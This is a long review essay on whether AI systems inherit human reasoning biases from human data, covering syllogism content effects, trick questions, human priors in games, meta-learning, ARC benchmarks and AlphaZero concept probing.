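A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with believable conclusions when it had to answer at once, but only 61% of those with unbelievable ones. Under the same condition, it correctly judged 98% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 68% of those with believable ones. These gaps give a content effect of 0.35. The effect fell to about 0.10 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. For a Qwen3 model trained to reason, it fell from 0.21 to less than 0.02.

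Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid, subtracted the average when it judged them invalid, and did the same for true and false statements. The two resulting directions were very similar. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. Models whose two directions were more similar showed a larger content effect in their ordinary answers. Correcting for the overlap reduced the content effect and raised accuracy without changing the training data.

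Believability still affects how small models judge whether an argument is valid. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a language-processing contest, found a large content effect of this kind in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In the paper's system, the model translates each argument into logical symbols, and Prover9, an automated theorem prover, decides whether it is valid. Prover9 uses only the symbols, so believability can affect the result only through a bad translation.

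### Trick questions

Each question on the Cognitive Reflection Test has a tempting wrong answer. In a variant of one question, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. When asked how much the rice cooker costs, many people subtract $40 from $200 and answer $160, but the correct answer is $80.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that tempting but wrong answers became more common as OpenAI's models grew larger, then much less common with ChatGPT. An earlier version of the study, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gives figures for 150 problems that invite such answers and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills.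 The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 87% of the 150 problems and the right answer to 5%. ChatGPT answered 79.5% of all 200 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97% correctly.

When the researchers removed the "more than" wording, GPT-3 got every problem of the rice-cooker type right, which shows that it could do the arithmetic. Asking it to think step by step raised its score on the 150 problems to only 18%, but when the prompt included 45 questions with correct answers, it got 77.5% of the full set right. A model can therefore make a human error by default even when it is able to avoid it.

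OpenAI did not publish how it trained ChatGPT or GPT-4, so we can't tell which change removed the errors. Hagendorff and Fabi used new variants so that the models could not rely on remembered answers, and they think it unlikely that OpenAI trained its models on this kind of test. Both models learned from an enormous amount of human text, but this evidently did not make the errors permanent. Later commercial models also avoid the errors that earlier studies reported on the classic tests, according to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026). That is weaker evidence because the classic questions and their answers are widely available online.

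### Judgement calls without a proof

Reasoning seems to help much less on questions that a model can't answer by working in steps. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected 2.8 million responses. Kraishan (2026) notes in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less sensitive to how a choice was worded but had no similar advantage on the other biases.

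Kraishan gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In the anchoring problems, for example, one version mentioned a number that might pull the estimate towards it. The score was the average shift between the two versions as a fraction of the answer scale, and it was positive if the model shifted in the same direction as people do.

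| Bias | Average shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (estimates move towards a number in the question) | +0.16 | Same direction as people |
| Framing (choices depend on whether the wording stresses gains or losses) | −0.34 | Opposite direction |
| Loss aversion (losses count for more than equal gains) | −0.59 | Opposite in every model, but uncertain |
| Confirmation (favouring evidence for an existing belief) | −0.14 | Opposite in every model, but uncertain |
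| Escalation (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.07 | Opposite in every model, but uncertain |
| Availability (judging frequency by what comes easily to mind) | −0.04 | No clear effect |

Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce any of the biases, though few of the models reasoned for long. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of about 620 of the 8,192 tokens it was allowed, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120. There were also only five problems for each bias, so most of the reversals are uncertain.

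Copying does not easily explain the reversals, because a model that copied people's biases should move in the same direction as people. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained the models so heavily towards "rational" answers that the models overshot, but he did not test this. Other tests give conflicting results on particular biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly did better than people on a confirmation-bias task but showed availability effects when judging how common words were.

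### Moral advice and the effect of chat training

Moral dilemmas provide the best evidence that some biases come from later training. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model might advise against leaving a job when asked "Should I leave?" and against staying when asked "Should I stay?"

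Cheung told 404 Media that this second bias was quite surprising because people in the study did not have it. Her team then compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had both biases, according to PsyPost, but the pretrained version did not. Neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments.

In this case, models that had learned from human text, and even from human choices, avoided the biases until a company tried to make them behave well. Removing human text from pretraining would not fix that. Human data may still contribute to the biases, though, since chat training usually relies on human ratings and examples. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists both the pretraining text and the biases of human raters among the causes of such errors.

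### Tasks where thinking makes things worse

People sometimes do worse on a task when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) took six tasks on which psychologists had found this effect and compared models that wrote out their reasoning with models that answered directly.

| Task | Why thinking in words hurts people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
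| Recognizing strings from an invented grammar | The pattern is hard to describe | Large drops in several models |
| Recognizing a face | Words describe faces poorly | Worse in all six models |
| Learning labels with exceptions | Explaining encourages broad rules | Slower in all models, by up to 331% |
| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | Usually better |
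| Tilting glasses of water | Imagining the movement works better | Roughly the same |
| Choosing between options with many features | There is too much to remember | Better |

In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller set of problems, GPT-4o answering directly scored 94% and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 57.7%. That larger gap is less informative because it compares two different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well whether it answered directly or reasoned first.

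Liu and colleagues think the parallel holds in the first three tasks because models share the limits of language, which is poorly suited to describing faces and favours simple rules, and fails in the others because the limits there are specific to people. Models have been trained on plenty of formal logic and can refer back to a long list of features, while the participants mostly had no training in logic and had to rely on memory. In the glasses task, people benefit from imagining the movement, but language models have no such ability to lose. This fits the account of human biases as adaptations to human limits, and Griffiths coauthored both papers.

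Newer models can still overthink. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that longer reasoning helped with questions about people's intentions but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model reasoned its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning also improved results, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of the failures.

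### Errors that come from predicting text

Some errors come from a model's training task and have no close human counterpart. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "the cat sat" becomes "gur png fng". Someone who looks up each letter in a table would find "sat the cat" as easy to decode as "the cat sat", but GPT-4 did much better when the hidden message was a likely sentence. It also did better with the 13-letter shift, which is common online, than with a rare shift that is no harder. Similarly, it did better with the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit than with an equally simple formula with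 unfamiliar numbers.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, McCoy and colleagues found large improvements over earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But o1 still did better when the correct answer was a more probable piece of text, so reinforcement learning had reduced the effect of pretraining without removing it.

These errors are a drawback of learning from text, whether or not people wrote it. A model trained to predict the output of random programs should also favour likely outputs. An untrained learner would avoid this bias, but so far it would also be unable to understand the test questions.

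### Would a model without human data avoid human errors?

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effect. The models may copy bad inferences from human writing. Or they may rely on believability because most of the text they are trained to predict is believable, much as people rely on it because most situations they meet are familiar. If the second explanation is right, a system trained on text with no bad arguments could have the same bias.

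A reasoner that can't follow an argument's logic can sensibly judge the argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose half of all arguments are valid, and that valid arguments reach a true conclusion 90% of the time and invalid ones 50% of the time. An argument with a true conclusion then has a 64% chance of being valid, and one with a false conclusion has a 17% chance. Judging by the conclusion becomes an error in an experiment that makes believability and validity independent, or when the reasoner could have checked the logic.

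Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that some biases can be reasonable. Most people prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% death rate, although the two rates are equivalent. But a doctor may choose the positive wording because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to it isn't necessarily being foolish. They consider whether developers should remove all such biases or keep those that work well in practice, but endorse neither option because both assume that someone could build an objective AI system. Their defence of some biases is reasonable for advice and decisions under uncertainty, but it doesn't excuse wrong answers to problems with one correct answer, such as the price of a rice cooker.

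So a model's sharing a human error is only weak evidence that it would reason better without human data. A direct test would give the same questions to two models of similar general ability, only one of which had learned from human text. None of these studies makes that comparison. AlphaGo Zero and the networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained on the output of computer programs couldn't serve as the model without human text, because they can't read syllogisms.

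A smaller experiment could separate the two explanations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing a model's training data and checking whether the content effect still appears. Researchers could write a large body of text about an invented world, in which most statements are true and every argument is valid, and train a small model on it. If that model still judged arguments by their conclusions, it could not have learned to do so by copying fallacies. Training a second model on the same text with common human fallacies added would show how much copied fallacies strengthen the effect.

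## Experiments that add or remove human-like priors

Because experimenters can't remove people's assumptions about the world, they can instead redesign a task so that those assumptions no longer help. How much slower people become at the task is then an estimate of how much the assumptions helped. Other researchers have given a program some of the assumptions that people have and measured how much faster it learns.

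### Hiding familiar things in a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, collects a key and takes it to a door. They did not tell the players any of this. They then changed how the game looked or how its controls worked, but kept the shortest route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

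| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like coins and ice cream, and the key and door look like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space has textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
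| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the game so that objects fell sideways raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The hardest version kept normal gravity and controls, but many people gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep them playing. If the 20-minute average for this version excludes people who quit, it probably understates the difficulty.

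Some of the slowdown might have come from a more cluttered screen. To check this, the researchers ran a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The program also earned rewards for curiosity, which kept it exploring before it first reached the goal. New graphics doubled the time people needed for the small game from one minute to two, but the program took about 4 million actions with either set of graphics. Disguising the objects, hiding them among decoys or obscuring the platforms did not significantly affect its performance.

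The program did slow down when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, taking nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patterns similarly wherever they appear. So the program already had one of the priors that people use, although nobody had tried to make it human-like.

Dubey and colleagues rank the priors by how much people slowed down without them. The most important was the expectation that anything that stands out is worth investigating, and the second was that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what particular objects are for and knowing where one can walk or climb were about equal in third place, and knowing how to operate a particular object came last. Babies seem to acquire these priors in a similar order. They have a basic notion of objects by about two months, group things by similarity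 at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months.

The order of the top two is uncertain, because the times were almost equal and each version also hid something else. Adding decoys to the plain-block version slowed people by 3.4 minutes, and making every platform look different slowed them by 2.9 minutes beyond the effect of the textures. It is clearer that general assumptions mattered more than specific facts about keys and ladders.

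These priors can also make people do worse. In another small game, a robot could walk straight to a princess, which ended the game, or find rewards hidden in the empty space around her. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went directly to her. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much. The designers meant the game to mislead people, but a scientist with a strong idea of where the answer must be could miss something in a similar way.

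### EMPA: objects, goals and physics written in by hand

The masked game helps explain why people learn games quickly, but it doesn't show that a machine with the same priors would learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) with a program called EMPA, which starts with simple versions of the assumptions that psychologists have found in infants.

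EMPA assumes that every game consists of three things:

- **Kinds of object.** Each kind may stay still, fly in a straight line, move at random, or chase or avoid another kind.
- **Rules for contact.** When two objects touch, one might push, destroy, collect or transform the other. Nothing happens at a distance, and all objects of one kind follow the same rules.
- **Ways to win or lose.** A game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

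With ten kinds of object, this allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. EMPA starts by giving them all equal probability and uses Bayes's rule to find the ones that best explain its observations. Its human-like prior therefore lies almost entirely in which games it can represent.

The same assumptions guide EMPA's exploration. It looks for pairs of objects that it has never seen touch and plans a route to bring them together, even if this takes many steps. To win, it divides the goal into smaller goals, such as reaching a key before a door, and simulates possible actions in its model of the game.

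Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, most of which people learned within 1,000 actions. Everything on the screen was a plain coloured block, so people couldn't recognize a key or a monster by its appearance. The measure of learning efficiency was

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / actions taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 actions scores 0.005, about 1,600 times as much as one who wins two levels in 250,000 actions.

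EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them on about two-thirds. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 actions, while DDQN needed 250,000 for the first two and had not solved the others after a million.

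Exploration accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers made EMPA explore mostly at random but left its other assumptions in place, it failed about as many games as DDQN. We would expect this from the 20-step example, since many of these games give no reward until the player does several things in the right order.

But EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image. The researchers also wrote the games in the same description language that EMPA uses for its models, so the correct explanation was always among its candidates. EMPA could not represent a switch that opens a door across the room, because objects in its models affect each other only by touching. The experiment shows how much a prior can help when it fits the task perfectly. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the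 approach would work as well when the prior fits less closely, and they say less structured systems might one day learn as fast.

### Training a prior into an ordinary network

Meta-learning can give a network a prior without a programmer writing it in. The network trains on many small tasks of one type until it can learn a new task of that type from a few examples. The choice of tasks determines the prior.

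*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) used this method to teach a neural network compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In an invented language, for example, "dax" might mean a red circle, "zup" a yellow circle, and "fep" that the previous word applies three times. Someone who has seen "fep" only in "dax fep" should be able to work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles. Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability.

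The researchers generated a new set of rules for each training task. The network saw some instructions with their meanings, then had to interpret new combinations. Word meanings changed from task to task, so memorizing them was useless, and the network had to learn to work them out from examples. It was an ordinary transformer with no added components for handling symbols.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples in such a language, then interpreted ten new instructions and got 80.7% right. The trained network got 82.4% right when its answers were sampled according to the probabilities it gave them, and the best version got everything right when it always chose its most probable answer. The network had also learned to make mistakes that people sometimes made, such as giving every word its own circle, as if "fep" were a colour.

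Lake and Baroni put such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them, which makes this last result less surprising. A network trained only on correct answers was worse at predicting people's answers. But on two standard machine-learning tests, where the goal was only to be right, they used no human behaviour, and error rates fell below 1% on tasks with new words and new combinations of words. So the networks acquired the useful part of the human prior, combining parts by rule, without the errors. These tasks didn't require them to handle new sentence structures, which is harder.

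A later study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found a similar effect of meta-learning with combinations of colours and animals. Like people on this task, the network also learned better when examples of one kind were grouped together than when they were mixed with others.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, specified their prior more exactly:

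1. They started with a Bayesian model that builds artificial languages from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating a piece. Languages with short descriptions are more probable.
2. They drew many languages at random from this model.
3. For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on some of the language's strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better.

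The finished network's initial weights encode no particular language, but they make simple languages of this type easy to learn. On 56 new languages, the network needed nearly as few examples as a symbolic Bayesian program. An identical network without this preparation needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, while the prepared network took at most two and a half minutes.

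The advantage was much smaller for English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents spoke to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each point. The prepared network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With one thirty-second of the data and a much smaller network, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4. A good prior saves a limited number of examples, as the Bayesian calculation predicts, so it helped little when the networks had 8.5 million words to learn from.

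The prior helped most with the patterns it was designed for. The prepared network was usually better at following sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which repeat a piece as the artificial languages do. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people are born with this prior. Cognitive scientists still disagree about which assumptions children bring to language, and this method lets researchers compare how networks with different priors learn.

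### Similarities that people see

Another way to make a system more human-like is to change which things it treats as similar. If a network represents a lizard as similar to a leaf because both are green, it won't learn much about animals from one picture of a lizard. Representational alignment is how closely a system's internal similarities match people's judgments of similarity.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how alignment should affect learning from a few examples. Imagine a teacher who describes an unseen object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a bus?" If the student's similarities differ from the teacher's with probability ε, the number of answers the student needs is proportional to

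1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)]

When the student and teacher disagree 10% of the time, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly matched student, and at 30% it needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless, but at 90% the student again needs only about 1.9 times as many, because it can assume the teacher's answers are usually backwards and reverse them. A graph of performance against alignment should therefore be U-shaped.

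One study compared 491 image-recognition networks with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most human-like networks were best at learning new categories from a few examples, but the least human-like did better than those in the middle. A similar pattern appeared when networks trained on photographs had to recognize black-and-white sketches. When networks were ranked by the alignment measure that best predicted performance, the five most aligned got 48% right, the five closest to average alignment got 27%, and the five least aligned got 38%.

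The left side of the U may have little to do with the theory. The theory puts the low point at 50% disagreement, while the statistical test put it at the networks' average alignment, which needn't be the same. It is also hard to see how a network would come to judge similarity backwards. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that every network in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. A few such designs could produce the left side by themselves. Either way, a network can learn quickly without resembling people.

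The right side also has an alternative explanation. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that networks with very different designs and training learned some of the same features from natural images, and that these shared features best matched activity in human brains. If good learners of any kind converge on these features, alignment with people might be a sign that a network has learned well rather than the reason it learns well.

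Testing whether alignment itself helps requires changing it, as Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They used 4.7 million human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out to adjust a large vision network, so that it gave similar answers with similar degrees of uncertainty. They then used this network to label 10 million sets of three photographs, far more than people could have judged, and trained other networks on those labels.

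The training mainly improved broad distinctions. Before it, networks often grouped pictures by colour, texture or background, so pictures of lizards ended up near pictures of plants. Afterwards, they were closer to pictures of other animals. On odd-one-out questions about very different things, the networks' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. This was higher than the 62% agreement between two people chosen at random, because the networks were predicting the majority's answer.

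Accuracy after learning from one labelled picture per category also rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and test. The networks got better at recognizing unusual members of familiar categories, and their accuracy on photographs that image classifiers often mislabel rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, though some of the gain could have come from the teacher network, which had learned a great deal before it saw any human judgements. The tests also used categories that people had defined. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that human similarity judgements may not help with protein folding or drug design, where a system needs to match physical laws instead. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people's judgements contain flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

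### ARC and the solvers that never read a word

The coloured-grid puzzles that Case and Danger's system attempted come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test built around human-like priors. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original version in 2019 so that a solver would need only core knowledge: knowing that objects hold together and persist, that some things have goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry. Language and school knowledge are not supposed to help, so systems that learn efficiently should score well.

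Two very small networks have solved many ARC puzzles without any training on text. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC (2025) has about 76,000 parameters and no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and searches for the shortest description of the grids, including the missing answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original test. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises a draft answer and its working notes. It solved 45%. Unlike CompressARC, it first trained on other ARC puzzles, on the worked examples from the test puzzles, and on many copies with the colours swapped or the grids rotated.

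Neither network has a built-in idea of an agent with goals. Liao and Gu designed theirs to treat colours as interchangeable and to respect rotations and reflections, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's altered copies of the puzzles taught the Tiny Recursive Model much the same thing. These priors are about symmetry and simplicity, which suit the puzzles but are hardly unique to people. The Tiny Recursive Model still relied on human data, since people made all the puzzles it trained on.

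On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8%, roughly five points below Case and Danger's hand-written system. Both scores are low, so they are weak evidence of which approach is better.

Large models score far higher on the original test, and were already ahead when these two small networks appeared. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

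The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. This is close to what Tsividis and colleagues asked of EMPA. People can solve every game, but the best general AI model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so it is not simply the share of games solved.

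Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. The 37-point gap between two ways of running the same model suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of a long game rather than a missing concept of objects or goals.

Astra's score suggests that nobody has to program human-like priors into a model, but it doesn't show that those priors are unnecessary. Astra learned from a large amount of human writing and could easily have picked up ideas about objects, keys and enemies from it. CompressARC is better evidence that a system can manage without human data, but it solves only a fifth of much easier puzzles.

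### Tenenbaum's case for building in world models

Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on EMPA, thinks that language models learn in the wrong order. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence begins with the ability to model the world and choose actions, which mice and infants can do without language, and that language later extends this ability. Companies that scale up language models start with text prediction and hope that world models will emerge. He thinks this is why their systems can be brilliant at one task and poor at an easier one. For example, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME in December 2025 but less than 75% on a mathematics contest for third and fourth graders.

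He would use a language model mainly as a translator. Suppose someone reads the results of several canoe races and has to judge how strong one of the paddlers is. In the prototype that Tenenbaum describes:

1. The language model turns the race results and the question into fragments of code.
2. It suggests what might matter, such as each paddler's strength and effort, and how these might be related.
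3. It combines all this into a small probabilistic program, a program that describes how likely different outcomes are.
4. Bayesian inference on that program produces the answer.

The program covers only this problem, so the calculation stays manageable. If the reader then learns that a paddler slept badly, the system can add tiredness to the model. Tenenbaum reports that the prototype matched people's judgements much more closely than a language model did on its own.

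Tenenbaum's other main evidence concerns physics. A program that simulates falling blocks can predict people's judgements about whether a tower is stable. A January 2025 study found that leading models that accept images matched these judgements poorly, even though they could name the blocks' colours. When Tenenbaum's colleagues used a language model to translate written descriptions of blocks into a simulation, the predictions were almost as good as with pictures.

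Much of this evidence measures how well a system matches people, which is the right measure for psychology. For building a better reasoner, the relevant measure is how often the system is right about the tower. A simulation that reproduces people's mistakes would match people well but score badly on accuracy.

The experiments with EMPA and the masked game support Tenenbaum's claim that assumptions about objects and goals make learning much faster, but they give less support to his view of where those assumptions should come from. Lake and Baroni, and McCoy and Griffiths, trained useful priors into ordinary networks, so a system doesn't need to reason in symbols to have them. However, McCoy and Griffiths needed a symbolic model to generate the training tasks, which gives Tenenbaum's view some support.

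The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against the stronger version of his argument. He says brains are built to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by acting in it, and general-purpose models' scores on that task rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. His examples of uneven ability come from models that OpenAI has since replaced. But he also argues that systems built his way would need far less data, computing and energy. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure that, because they depend on how many actions a model takes in a new game, not on how much training it needed beforehand.

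Tenenbaum admits that people wrote at least part of the code for the world models in every area where his approach predicts human reasoning well. The newer prototype is meant to remove that dependence by having a language model write the code. Because the language model learned what matters in a canoe race from human text, the prototype relies on human data as well as on human-like priors.

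## Studies of whether people can understand reasoning not learned from people

People can read the code of Tenenbaum's world models, but to find out why AlphaZero chooses a move, they have to interpret the numbers inside a neural network that learned chess only from its own games.

### Finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. A linear probe is a formula that tries to recover one fact about the position from the numbers in one layer:

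estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's numbers. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to positions where they already know the answer, then test the formula on new positions. If it works, the layer contains the fact in a form that is easy to extract.

The probe has to be simple. A powerful enough probe could work out from the board position alone whether a king is in check, so its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero.

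McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes for chess concepts to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on up to 30,000 more. They took some concepts from the evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, and programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They also ran the probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. The probes did badly there for many concepts, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute that information during training.

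*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer version of the study, reports that from the tenth layer onwards a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75, so its squared errors were less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average. Probes also did well at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead before the tree search begins.

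AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first. King safety and mobility began to affect its evaluations much more after about 32,000 of its million training steps, and by 128,000 steps its relative piece values were close to those in beginners' books. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor of the study, compared games between successive versions and also noticed that its grasp of material improved before its grasp of king safety. This order would be familiar to a chess teacher. In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, although people learn them early.

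### What the probes missed

A few concepts were almost impossible to recover from any layer, and many of the poorly predicted ones concerned pawns. This may be a fault of the method, because the probes had to use as few of the layer's numbers as possible. Information about pawns may be spread across more of those numbers, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

Other concepts, such as threats, were easier to predict from the early layers of the trained network than from the late ones. The network may discard this information after using it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

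McGrath and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns of activity in the network without starting from a list of human concepts. They could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Known human concepts therefore explain the least about the layers closest to the final choice of move, which are the ones we would most like to understand.

In all 12 of the positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, while AlphaZero's network apparently has to account for them itself. A probe could therefore score poorly because of a difference like this as easily as because the network lacks a concept.

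Probes also show only correlation. A layer may contain information about king safety that the network never uses, or information about something else that usually goes with king safety. Researchers could test whether the network uses the information by altering the relevant numbers and seeing whether the chosen move changes. But McGrath and colleagues warn that this could put the network into a state it never reaches in real play, and so produce nonsense.

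The study is good evidence that a system can acquire human-like concepts without human data. It doesn't show that those concepts are enough to explain AlphaZero's play, and a method that starts from a list of human concepts can't find any others.

### Extracting concepts that people may not have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's plans instead. For a given position, they took the line of play that its search preferred and some lines that it rejected. They then looked for the smallest list of weights, v, such that

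v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is a layer's numbers at one step of the preferred line and z⁻ is its numbers at the same step of a rejected line.

Suppose the layer had only two numbers. Along the preferred line they are (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and along the rejected line they are (1, 2) and then (1, 1). If v is (1, 0), the preferred line scores 3 and then 4, and the rejected line scores 1 both times. The first number is enough to separate the lines, so the second can have a weight of zero. Schut and colleagues treat v as a candidate concept and look for other positions where the same weights separate AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They use those positions as puzzles to illustrate the concept.

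Many candidates were useless, so the team filtered them:

- **Late learning.** They searched positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Candidates for which they found no suitable student made up 97.6% of the total, and they discarded these. For the concepts they kept, training on the concept's own puzzles helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
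- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than two candidates in 100 passed both of the last two filters.

The novelty test works indirectly, by running the grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and looking at which patterns of activity they produce. Because it measures what people have played rather than what they know, it could count an idea as new when a grandmaster understands it but opponents never allow it on the board.

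### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

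| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of six percentage points printed beside it fits 16.)

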